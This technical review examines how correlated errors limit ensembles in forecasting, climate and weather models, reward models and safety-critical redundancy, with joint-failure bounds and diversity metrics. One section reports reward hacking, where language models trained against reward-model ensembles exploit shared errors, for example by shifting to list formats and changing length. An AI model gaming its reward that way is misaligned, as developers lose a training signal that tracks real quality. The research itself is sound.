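Dudley and Eisenberg propose rewarding models for the part of their error that is independent of the ensemble's, provided they still beat the naive forecast. Modelers could penalize correlation with the ensemble's errors during training, and agencies could publish how much each model improves the ensemble. Organizers could also average similar models before combining the groups. Suppose eight models always make the same error, a ninth makes independent errors, and each model's error has a standard deviation of 10. The error of a plain average has a standard deviation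 of 9.0, but averaging the eight first and then averaging the result equally with the ninth reduces it to 7.1.

Dudley and Eisenberg do not test these proposals on real forecasts, and they acknowledge that correlations change over time. Averaging within groups seems the safest proposal, because it needs only a rough idea of which models are alike. A penalty on correlation could make models less accurate, as happened with some of the classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues trained.

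### Climate models with common code

Climate models also come from many institutions but are not independent. They simulate the physics of the atmosphere and ocean on a grid, and use simplified formulas, called parameterizations, for processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. In their review *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) note that research groups share parameterizations, literature, ideas for representing processes, and data for evaluating their models. Two models may therefore agree because they share an assumption.

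Climate models also share code. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, 2022) describes groups exchanging model components and starting new models from copies of existing code. It reconstructs the ancestry of 167 models and finds 12 main families.

Researchers often express this dependence as an effective number of models. One definition is the equivalent number of independent models for averaging, M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ). Another uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of the matrix of error correlations, which measure how much of the variation belongs to each separate pattern of error:

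effective number = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If every pair has correlation ρ, this equals M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ²), which is larger than the first definition gives. With 24 models and ρ = 0.4, the first definition gives 2.4 and the second gives 5.1. The first is the better guide to how much averaging helps. Because the definitions can differ this much, published estimates depend heavily on the method. In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 climate models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones.

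Knutti and colleagues proposed a way to allow for dependence in 2017 by giving model i a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

where Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model j, and the sum covers all the other models. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how quickly the weight responds to these distances. A model with one exact duplicate and no other close relatives gets half its usual weight, so the pair counts as one model.

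Similar output is imperfect evidence that two models are dependent, because independent models also agree when both are right. Weighting models by code family avoids this problem, but it cannot detect an assumption that developers of different families took from the same literature. Neither approach can measure errors in projections for 2100, and errors that were nearly independent in the past may become more correlated in a warmer climate.

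### Weather models that share a training record

Learned weather models are much easier to check, since the true weather is known within days. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces by combining observations with a physics model.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten learned models with widely different architectures from 30 starting dates. They compared the forecasts with ERA5 and calculated

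error consensus ratio = (squared error of the ten-model average) / (average squared error of one model)

The ratio is defined in terms of shared and individual errors, but the ambiguity decomposition shows that it equals the mean squared error of the ensemble average divided by the average mean squared error of the individual models. Ten models with independent, unbiased and equally large errors would have a ratio of 0.1. For forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which lies about 5.5 km up and shows large weather systems, the ratio was about 0.50 after one day, peaked at 0.62 around day 8 and was 0.59 on day 15. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.51 on day 1 and 0.60 on day 7.

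The reciprocal of the ratio is an effective number of models. By this measure, the ten models were equivalent to about two independent ones on day 1 and 1.6 on day 8. Averaging reduced the typical error by about 29% on day 1 and 21% on day 8.

Garg and colleagues attribute much of the shared error to the unpredictability of the atmosphere, which affects every model. This is probably correct for forecasts a week ahead, but it is less convincing for surface temperature, where the ratio was already 0.63 after six hours, before small disturbances had much time to grow, and fell to 0.56 after one day. Shared training data and similar training losses may explain part of the early shared error, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

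At fine scales (wavelengths under about 800 km), models of the same architectural family had more similar amounts of error than models of different families. This comparison measures only the amount of error at each scale, so it does not show whether the errors occur in the same places.

The measured correlations also leave out mistakes in ERA5 itself. If ERA5 is wrong about a region, a model that reproduces the mistake gets a good score. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of learned climate models, trains and scores all of them on ERA5. It acknowledges that observations poorly constrain some ERA5 variables, including surface precipitation, and some ERA5 climate trends. A distance model has the same problem if it is tested with the miscalibrated rangefinder that produced its training data.

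### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Shared errors matter most in extreme weather, when a bad forecast can lead to deaths. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on events that broke the local 1979–2017 record for the calendar month. ERA5 contains 162,751 such heat records for 2020, although one heatwave can produce many of them at neighboring grid points.

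The learned models usually had lower average error than the European Centre's main physics model, but they did worse than it on records at almost all lead times. They predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the record. Averaging the three learned models would still give an error in the same direction.

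Zhang and colleagues also report that the learned models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. They base this on the correlation between yes-or-no indicators of whether each model forecast a record. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation is also positive when models correctly forecast the same records. The consistent direction of the errors is better evidence.

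Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern in four extreme events. In the February 2021 freeze in Texas, each additional standard deviation of cold added between 0.34 and 0.56 standard deviations of error to the five-day forecasts, in the same direction for every model. If the standard deviation is 5 °C, this is about 1.7 to 2.8 °C. Errors in extreme heat were less uniform. For the European Centre's own learned model, the added error per standard deviation was near zero in the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest but about 0.44 in the Texas freeze, so good performance on one kind of extreme did not carry over to another.

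### Why accurate models can miss the same record

The training loss can make models underestimate extremes even if their training data contain no gap. Suppose that, given everything observable today, tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. A forecast of 39 °C has the lowest expected squared error, so every model trained perfectly on that loss predicts 39 °C. Half the time, the temperature sets a new record of 42 °C and all the models underestimate it by 3 °C. Changing the architecture or collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

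Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that much of the learned models' apparent weakness comes from the kind of forecast being compared. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast close to the mean of the possible outcomes, while a single run of a physics model represents one possible outcome and can be more extreme. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which represent the range of outcomes, testing two learned systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against the European Centre's 50-member physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022.

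The table shows how often a heat record was hotter than every member of an ensemble had predicted. Each such case is a joint failure in the dangerous direction, although the count includes misses of any size. The ranges cover forecasts from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every member |
|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble with statistical correction | 9–16% |
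| WeatherGen | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% |

The physics ensemble's members differ too little from each other and tend to forecast temperatures that are too low. Wessel and colleagues' correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, adjusts both the mean and the spread. It prevented most of the joint misses without adding a new model, but it also caused the ensemble to predict records too often. The learned ensembles predicted about the right number of records and scored better overall.

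The result weakens the claim that learned models cannot forecast records, but it covers only one variable in one year. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that learned models extrapolate poorly beyond their training data. Zhang and colleagues checked that their ranking held when they selected events by the forecast instead of by the outcome.

The choice of reference data made a large difference. The main results use the European Centre's operational estimate of the weather. Developers had fine-tuned both learned systems on data from that estimate. It contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. An earlier model trained on ERA5 did best when scored against ERA5 and worst when scored against the operational estimate. Wessel and colleagues conclude that learned models inherit the biases of their training data.

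They therefore also tested the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Both learned systems still beat the physics ensemble, but 50–52% of station records were above the forecasts of every learned member, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Part of the increase is probably because a station measures one spot while a forecast covers a grid cell many kilometers wide. The increase still suggests that scores against data like those used in training can greatly understate how often all members miss the same event.

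### Reward models under optimization

A reward model is a network that predicts a numerical score for how much people would like a text. It often learns from pairs of texts in which a person has marked the better one. Developers then train a language model to produce texts that score highly, or generate several texts and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods favor texts that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. This is a severe test for an ensemble because both methods select for inputs on which the combined score is too high, whereas the weather does not depend on the errors of forecasting models.

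Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two ways of making reward models differ. They pretrained five language models of each size on general text, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

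The reward models differed more on texts that one of them had selected. Models from other pretraining runs gave these texts clearly lower scores, while those from the same run tended to share the selecting model's overestimate. Models fine-tuned with different seeds therefore still shared much of their error.

Ensembles of reward models worked less well when their members shared a pretraining run. In one test, reward models chose the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether each choice was better than a summary from the original language model. Choices by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. An average of five that shared a pretraining run won 87.3%, and an average of five from separate runs won 90%. The judge had learned from the same preference data as the models it judged, so its errors may correlate with theirs. A separate language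 model used as a judge also favored ensembles, but its judgments showed more reward hacking when developers trained the original language model on the reward models' scores.

Even in ensembles whose reward models were pretrained separately, all the models gave high scores to some of the same flaws. About 8% of answers in the preference data were in list format, but after Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. They suggest that training produces texts far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

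Adding reward models to an ensemble has a limited effect because averaging does not remove the error they share. Suppose each model's score is the sum of true quality, an error shared by all the models, and an individual error, all independent and with a variance of 1. One model's score then correlates 0.58 with true quality. Averaging five models raises the correlation to 0.67, and averaging infinitely many raises it only to 0.71. Selecting the highest-scoring text therefore still favors texts with a large positive shared error.

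Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, derive a similar limit for questions with two possible answers. They assume that m models have normally distributed scores of equal quality, where σ₀² is the variance of a score whose mean is 1, and that every pair has correlation η. The combined accuracy is then

Φ(√(m / (σ₀²(1 + (m − 1)η))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ₀ = 1, one model is right 84% of the time. Five models reach 98.7% if their scores are uncorrelated but only 89% if η = 0.6, and no number of models can exceed about 90% at that correlation.

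Wang and colleagues propose choosing the models' weights using a small set of examples with known true scores. Weights can be negative, so the method can reverse the influence of a misleading model. They report that this reduced reward hacking without lowering performance on visual questions and mathematics problems. A computer can check the answers to such tasks, but qualities such as helpfulness are much harder to check this way. The true scores also add information from outside the ensemble, so the improvement doesn't come from diversity alone.

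### What the members shared and how much they gained

For each ensemble, the table shows what the members had in common and what combining them achieved. In the second row, the weather models' correlation is from day 7 and their gain is from day 8.

| Ensemble | What the members shared | Average error correlation | Gain from combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 COVID-19 models | Mostly the same public health data and a few methods | 0.60, for cases | 24% less error than the median model, for deaths |
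| Ten weather models, about a week ahead | Mostly ERA5 training data, and the same starting conditions | 0.60 | 21% less typical error |
| Ten weather models, one day ahead | As above | 0.51 | 29% less typical error |
| Five reward models, separate pretraining | Preference data, network design and source of general text | Not reported | 90% of choices won, compared with 85.3% |
| Five reward models, one pretraining run | As above, plus the pretrained network | Not reported | 87.3% of choices won, compared with 85.3% |

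Combining models helped in every case, but much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. In terms of squared error, the 28 COVID-19 models were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, which is close to the figures for the ten weather models.

General-purpose language models may make even more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This suggests that unpredictable events alone do not make errors this similar, although the people may have answered easier or more varied questions.

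Performance on the worst inputs is more informative about safety than the average gain. The reward-model ensembles with separate pretraining won more comparisons, but their members still made the same recurring errors. A statistical correction to a single physics ensemble prevented most of the cases in which its members jointly missed a heat record. None of these studies reports how often every member's error exceeds a fixed tolerance on the same input.

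## Estimating and bounding the probability that all models fail together

Accurate models fail together so rarely that developers can seldom observe enough joint failures to estimate their rate directly. They usually measure each model's failure rate instead and assume something about how the failures are related. The estimate then depends far more on that assumption than on the individual failure rates. Some upper bounds on the probability of joint failure hold however the failures are related, but they are much higher than the probability calculated by assuming independence.

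### From failure correlation to joint failure

Suppose two members each have a tolerance failure with probability p, and their failure correlation is r. For each member, take an indicator that equals 1 on inputs where it fails and 0 elsewhere. Each indicator has variance p(1 − p). The product of the two equals 1 only when both members fail, so their covariance is P(both fail) − p². Since r is the covariance divided by the variance,

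P(both fail) = r·p(1 − p) + p²

With p = 0.0001 and r = 0.5, the members fail together with a probability of about 0.00005 (1 in 20,000), about 5,000 times the probability if they failed independently.

Dividing the formula by p gives r(1 − p) + p, the probability that one member fails on an input where the other has failed. For small p, this is almost exactly r + p. If p is 0.01%, even a failure correlation of 0.01 means that the second member fails on about 1% of the inputs where the first fails, so joint failure is about 100 times as common as under independence. Joint failure stays within twice the independent rate only if r is no larger than about p.

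### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers face the same problem with redundant hardware, and they most often use the beta factor, which Fleming introduced. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. The model splits each component's failure rate λ into independent failures and common-cause events that disable the whole group:

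λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf, and β = λ_ccf / λ

For failures per input instead of per hour, the probability that all M members fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)^M

With p = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, two members fail together on about 1 input in 100,000. Adding more members hardly changes this rate, because the first term does not depend on M. For two members and a small p, β almost equals the failure correlation.

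The model has no common-cause events that disable only part of a group. The alpha-factor model allows them by assigning a separate share of the failure events to each number of components that fail together. If a group of three has 100 failure events, of which 90 are single, 8 double and 2 triple, the shares are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate and very little about these shares.

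β is also hard to choose because there is little data on past common-cause failures. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the similarity that lets one cause affect several components. Its "partial beta" methods score qualitative attributes of a design, then add or multiply the scores. One scoring scheme, by design, keeps β within limits reported in earlier literature.

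For an ensemble, coupling factors would include the training data, preprocessing and camera, and one network could belong to several groups. Limits based on experience with other components may not suit neural networks. The classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues trained on separate data had failure correlations of about 0.6, which would imply that most of their failures had a common cause.

### Machida's model of overlapping errors

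Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, treats each model as having a set of inputs on which it fails. Suppose two models fail with probabilities f₁ and f₂, where f₁ is the smaller. Machida describes diversity with two measures:

- The overlap a is the fraction of the first model's failures that the second shares. A small overlap means high model diversity.
- The repeat probability b is the chance that the first model fails on a second view of a scene, such as an image from another camera, after failing on the first view. A small b means high input diversity.

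(Machida's symbols are α and β, but this β is not the beta factor.) The probability that both outputs are wrong depends on how the designer combines models and views:

- Two models with one view: a·f₁
- One model with two views: b·f₁
- Two models with a view each: f₁ × [ab + (1 − b)(f₂ − a·f₁)/(1 − f₁)]

The last formula considers two cases after the first model has failed. With probability b, the other view would have defeated the first model too, and the second model then fails on it with probability a. Otherwise, the second model fails at its average rate over the inputs that the first gets right. If f₁ = f₂ = 20%, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the three designs fail on 10%, 8% and 5.5% of scenes. (Machida's simplified version of the last formula gives 6%, because it does not follow from the longer one.)

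The formula for two models and two views probably underestimates the probability that both models fail. If the first model fails because snow covers the runway, the other view also shows snow. The second model is then more likely to fail than on an average input, even if the first model would have got that view right.

For a majority vote among three classifiers, Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, gives

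P(majority wrong) = P(1 and 2 wrong) + P(1 and 3 wrong) + P(2 and 3 wrong) − 2P(all wrong)

He tested this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine. The network alone was right on 98.91% of images, but the majority vote was right on only 98.07%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on 99.85%. All three models were wrong on 66 images, about 700 times as many as expected from independent errors.

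The published overlaps also show why the vote made more errors than the network. The vote corrected 20 images that only the network got wrong, but it introduced errors on 104 that only the network got right. A vote beats its best member only if it corrects more of these errors than it introduces, and a developer can count both on a test set. In regression, counting shared failures in the same way gives an upper limit on the median's failures, because the median can stay within tolerance when two members fail in opposite directions.

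### How much testing redundancy could save

Redundancy could make testing practical if failures were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how much test data would be needed to show that a driving system's perception is safer than a human driver. Their best case starts from one fatal accident per 250 million km on German roads and takes one image frame every 10 m, which gives 25 billion frames. They multiply this by 3 for 95% statistical confidence, by 10 because the public may expect more of machines, and by 2 because perception may cause only half of the accidents, for a total of 1.5 trillion frames. Labeling them at Germany's 2019 minimum wage would cost over €1 trillion, about a third of the country's annual economic output.

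If two subsystems fail independently, each needs to meet only the square root of the target failure rate, because the product of the two rates then meets the target. This reduces the test data required to about 52 million frames, including a separate test set for each subsystem. Gottschalk and colleagues base this figure on failures per kilometer. The same method gives about 5 million frames when based on failures per frame, because independent systems are less likely to fail on the same frame than somewhere in the same kilometer.

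A failure correlation of 0.01 removes most of the saving in test data. The joint failure rate is then about 1% of each subsystem's failure rate, so each subsystem's rate can be at most 100 times the target for the whole system, rather than the square root of that target. Verifying this takes about 15 billion frames, or 37 billion if the subsystems have separate test sets and each test meets the stricter confidence level that two tests require.

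Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. To get the full saving, r must be no larger than about p. Even if r is really zero, an estimate from N trials has a standard error of about 1/√N, so showing that r is below p takes roughly

N ≈ z² / p²

trials, where z depends on the confidence required and z² is about 2.7 at the lowest level they consider. But p² is the target failure rate for the whole system, and a direct test needs about 3/p² trials. The standard error relies on a normal approximation that is poor when the developer expects only about three joint failures. The conclusion still holds, because showing that r is below p means showing that joint failures occur at a rate below about 2p².

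A developer can avoid assumptions about dependence by running all the models on the same test inputs and counting joint failures. If none occur in N independent trials, the joint failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A test set of 181,000 inputs with no joint failures could support a claim that the rate is below about 1.7 per 100,000 inputs, provided the test inputs are representative of those in operation.

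### Ordinary errors and extreme errors

When failures are too rare to estimate the failure correlation, a developer may instead measure the error correlation ρ on ordinary errors and extrapolate to failures. This is risky because the members' extreme errors can be strongly dependent even when their ordinary errors are only moderately correlated.

Tail dependence measures how strongly extreme errors coincide. Let qᵢ(u) be the value that member i's error stays below with probability u. For overestimates, the tail dependence is

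λ = lim P(e₂ > q₂(u) given that e₁ > q₁(u)), as u approaches 1

where e₁ and e₂ are the two members' errors and λ no longer means a failure rate. If the errors are jointly normal and ρ is less than 1, λ is zero, so sufficiently extreme errors almost never coincide.

A common heavy-tailed alternative is the joint Student's t distribution. It arises when normally distributed errors are multiplied on each input by a random factor that both members share, and which is large on hard inputs. With ν degrees of freedom (fewer mean heavier tails),

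λ = 2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where T is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 3 and ρ = 0.6, λ is 0.37. The table compares the two models at that correlation, with each member's limit set so that it overestimates too much at the rate shown.

| One member exceeds its limit | The other also does, normal errors | The other also does, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
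| 1 input in 100 | 19% | 39% |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 9.5% | 38% |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 4.9% | 37% |
| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 37% |

When each member exceeds its limit on 1 in 10,000 inputs, both do so on about 5 inputs per million under the normal model and 37 per million under the heavy-tailed one. If the exceedances were independent, both would occur on 0.01 inputs per million. Even if ρ is zero, the heavy-tailed model has a tail dependence of 0.12.

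Heavy tails also make each member fail more often. In the runway example, with a standard deviation of 10 m and ρ = 0.6, two members are both more than 30 m too high on 1.4 inputs per 10,000 with normal errors and on 27 per 10,000 with the heavy-tailed errors. Counting how often both members exceed lower limits, such as 10, 15 and 20 m, is a useful check. If the data do not show the steady decline in the second column, the normal model is unsafe. A decline at 20 m does not guarantee that it continues to 30 m.

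### Why measurements on pairs are not enough

Knowing exactly how often each pair of members fails together does not determine how often three or more do. Suppose each of three members fails on 1% of inputs and each pair fails together on 0.1%. All three could then fail together on anywhere from 0% to 0.1% of inputs. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* illustrates this with several failure models that share one pairwise beta factor. The models give the same rate of joint failure for every pair but different rates for larger groups.

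Language models provide a large test, although their answers are scored only as right or wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on the normal distribution, fitted to how often pairs of models were wrong together, predicted only 2.1–2.3%. One with strong tail dependence predicted 2.6%. Chen attributes the gap to a few problems that every model gets wrong, a pattern that pairwise statistics cannot represent.

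With only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the predictions are probably too low, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A few wrong answers in the marking key would produce the same pattern. Chen also shows the effect of using the wrong correlation in the normal model. The normal model needs the correlation between the underlying continuous variables, which was 0.78. Using the average correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results, which was 0.53, gives a prediction of 0.16%, over 30 times too low.

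Collecting more data does not correct a wrong model of dependence. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* for confidence limits on a system's reliability. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around the reliability implied by the fitted model. If that reliability is too high, the interval will almost always exclude the true value once the sample is large enough.

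One proposed method searches over all joint distributions consistent with the measured rates and reports the worst case. In tests of four language-model agents working in sequence, the search could guarantee only that all four succeed at least 25% of the time when it used data on single agents and pairs. Adding data on groups of three raised the guarantee to 41%. The same search can give an upper limit on the probability that all members of an ensemble fail.

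### Limits that hold under any dependence

Some limits require only the members' individual failure rates. Two members cannot fail together more often than either one fails. The probability that at least one fails is p₁ + p₂ − P(both fail), which cannot exceed 1. Together, these facts give the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂

For two accurate models, the probability that both fail together can be anywhere from zero to the failure rate of the better model. Without evidence about how their failures depend on each other, adding the weaker model to the better one does not improve the guarantee.

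The median of three can be less reliable than one member. It fails only if at least two members fail, and the average number of failures per input is 3p. If two or more fail with probability P₂, they contribute at least 2P₂ to that average, so

P(median fails) ≤ P₂ ≤ 3p/2 = 1.5p

In the worst case, exactly two of the three members fail on each difficult input, both in the same direction, and each pair fails equally often. The table shows the possibilities for three members that each fail on 1 input in 10,000.

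| Event | Independent failures | Identical failures | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least two fail | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| At least one fails | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

Each row gives an upper bound on the failure probability for a different way of combining estimates. The first row applies to choosing the most cautious value, so this choice is never more dangerous than using the best member alone. The second row applies to the median. The mean can leave the tolerance only if at least one member does, so its failure probability is at most 3p, and the earlier models with rare 100 m errors come close to this limit.

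The argument for the median also applies to intervals. Suppose each member outputs an interval that misses the true value with probability at most α, and the system keeps every value that lies in more than half of the intervals. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) shows that the result contains the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α, however the intervals depend on one another. With three members, the bound improves to 1 − 1.5α.

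The majority set of three 95% intervals therefore has at least 92.5% coverage. If the intervals miss independently, coverage is about 99.3%, and if they are identical, it is 95%. A designer who needs guaranteed 95% coverage can start with three intervals of about 96.7% coverage. This adds little width, since the majority set is never wider than the widest input interval. The set can have gaps, and filling them gives the same result as Marzullo's fusion rule for three sensors and one assumed fault.

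These guarantees depend on the individual failure rates being right. If snow raises every member's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the upper bound on the median's failure rate in snow is 75%.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Multiplying two small probabilities is sometimes justified if the second is the probability that a channel will ever fail, rather than its failure rate. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby considered a system with two channels, A and B, that is safe on any input if either channel works. Channel A is complex and fails with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in use, and q is the probability that it is not perfect.

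The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B, the same for every input. Once p_A and q are known, a failure of A on some input therefore gives no information about it, and

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × q

This pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. With p_A = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the system fails on at most 1 input in a million. Unlike multiplying two failure rates, this calculation remains valid when some inputs are harder than others, because a perfect channel handles the hard inputs too. Knowing only that B fails on 1% of inputs would not justify the same calculation.

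The argument depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Testing alone cannot establish a small q, so the evidence must come mainly from B's simplicity and a proof that B meets its requirements. Those requirements must also be right, and B must receive correct measurements, because a proof about B's program does not protect against a broken sensor that feeds both channels.

An assessor is also uncertain about p_A and q, and a single mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement, could make both much worse than expected. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by giving such shared mistakes their own probability C and assuming that the system then always fails:

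P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × q

Here p_A and q are the assessor's average values if no shared mistake exists, and the assessor's remaining doubts about the two must be independent. If C is 1 in 100,000, the limit in the example rises from 1 in a million to 11 in a million, of which C contributes 10 in a million.

A neural network could serve as channel A but could hardly serve as channel B, because its error will almost certainly exceed the tolerance on some inputs. The relief valve in Marzullo's example is a better candidate for B, because a very short program can open it whenever the measured pressure is too high. A check that rejects only physically impossible estimates does not qualify, because many dangerous estimates are physically possible. False alarms from B need a separate analysis, because the argument covers only failures to act.

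### What diversity metrics measure

Developers often choose ensemble members by a diversity score instead of estimating joint failure, but many scores mostly measure accuracy. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) compared five scores with how much a majority vote improved on a group's best member, using 31,900 groups of two to four language models answering multiple-choice questions. In every group, some member correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong. Yet the vote beat the best member in only 10% of groups of three, or 19% when the best member was identified using separate questions.

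One score, the share of questions that two models do not both answer correctly, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the models' average error rate. The best member's accuracy and the group's average accuracy together explained 92% of the variation in disagreement and 86% in shared failures. After Kim controlled for these accuracies, only the shared-failure rate was related to the gain from voting in the same direction throughout the main tests. Groups with more shared failures gained less from voting, but the relation was modest and was weakest on hard questions.

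An identity explains part of this overlap. For two members,

average failure rate = P(both fail) + ½ P(exactly one fails)

For tolerance failures in regression, the rate at which two models disagree, meaning that exactly one fails, is the sum of their failure rates minus twice their joint failure rate. If each model fails on 1% of inputs and both fail on 0.2%, they disagree on 1.6%. At a fixed average failure rate, the disagreement rate therefore determines the joint failure rate, and vice versa. When the average failure rate varies, a pair can disagree more simply because one model is worse.

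Unequal failure rates distort other scores too. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that two common measures, the failure correlation and the Jaccard index, can reverse the apparent order of two conditions. The Jaccard index is the number of inputs on which both members fail, divided by the number on which at least one fails. In their main experiment, two copies of one language model had a Jaccard index of 0.90. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the dependence, but choosing that model from another company did not reduce it significantly further.

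The table shows such a reversal for two invented pairs. The odds ratio is the odds that the second member fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that the second fails when the first does not.

| Measure | Pair A, failing on 10% and 10% | Pair B, failing on 2% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 5% | 1.9% |
| Better member's failures that are shared | 50% | 95% |
| Jaccard index | 0.33 | 0.09 |
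| Failure correlation | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Odds ratio | 17 | 84 |

Pair B appears more diverse than pair A by the Jaccard index and the failure correlation, although its second member also fails on almost every input where the first one fails. Its members still fail together less often than those of pair A, but only because the better one is so accurate. A developer should therefore report the joint failure rate alongside the failure rate of the best member.

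### Coverage and certainty in object detection

Machida's digit experiments use two scores related to joint failure. Coverage is the share of inputs on which at least one model is right, and certainty is the share on which all are right. Adding a model cannot lower coverage or raise certainty. In a test on traffic signs, he gave one network four versions of each image: original, shifted, rotated and noisy. Coverage of stop signs stayed at 93% while certainty fell to 29%, so the extra versions added disagreement but corrected no failures.

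In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) extend both scores to images that contain several objects. For each image, they list the real objects and any that a detector falsely reports. Coverage is 1 minus the average share of these on which every detector errs, and certainty is 1 minus the average share on which at least one errs. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half on a standard measure, so position errors can count as failures, much as they do in regression.

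In tests of the scores on images from a driving simulator, a single detector had a coverage of 81%. Five different detectors using one camera raised this to 96%, while one detector using five cameras reached 90%. Pairs of detectors with different architectures usually had higher coverage than pairs from the same family.

But higher coverage did not always improve the output. In the test with five cameras, mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, fell from 0.52 to between 0.31 and 0.39, depending on how the system combined the detections. One reason is that an object can appear displaced or hidden in the side cameras. Coverage therefore indicates what a system could achieve if it always chose the right detector, which a real system may be unable to do.

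Nagao and Machida claim that the reliability of any voting rule lies between certainty and coverage. This is reasonable for rules that keep unanimous detections and select among the detectors' outputs, but only part of it applies to regression. Certainty is still a lower limit for the mean and the median, because both are within tolerance whenever every estimate is. Coverage is still an upper limit for the median of an odd number of members, because that median is always one member's output. It is not an upper limit for the mean, which can be exact even when every estimate fails, as when one estimate in the runway example is 40 m too high and the other is 40 m too low.

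## Designing redundancy around different sensors, physics and data

Bounds that hold under any dependence are too weak for most safety claims, so designers also try to remove the causes of models failing together. They do this mainly by giving each channel, meaning a complete path from a sensor to an estimate, different information. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov advise designers of autonomous vehicles not to assume that channels fail independently, and to base estimates of failure correlation on experiments where possible. They cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the similar primary systems they were meant to replace.

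### Different sensors

A second sensor that works on a different physical principle is unaffected by problems specific to the first, such as a dirty lens or low sun in front of a camera. Radar supplies its own signal, so glare does not affect it. Similarly, among networks that classify handwritten digits, giving each one a different view of the input lowered the correlation between their failures more than penalizing shared mistakes did.

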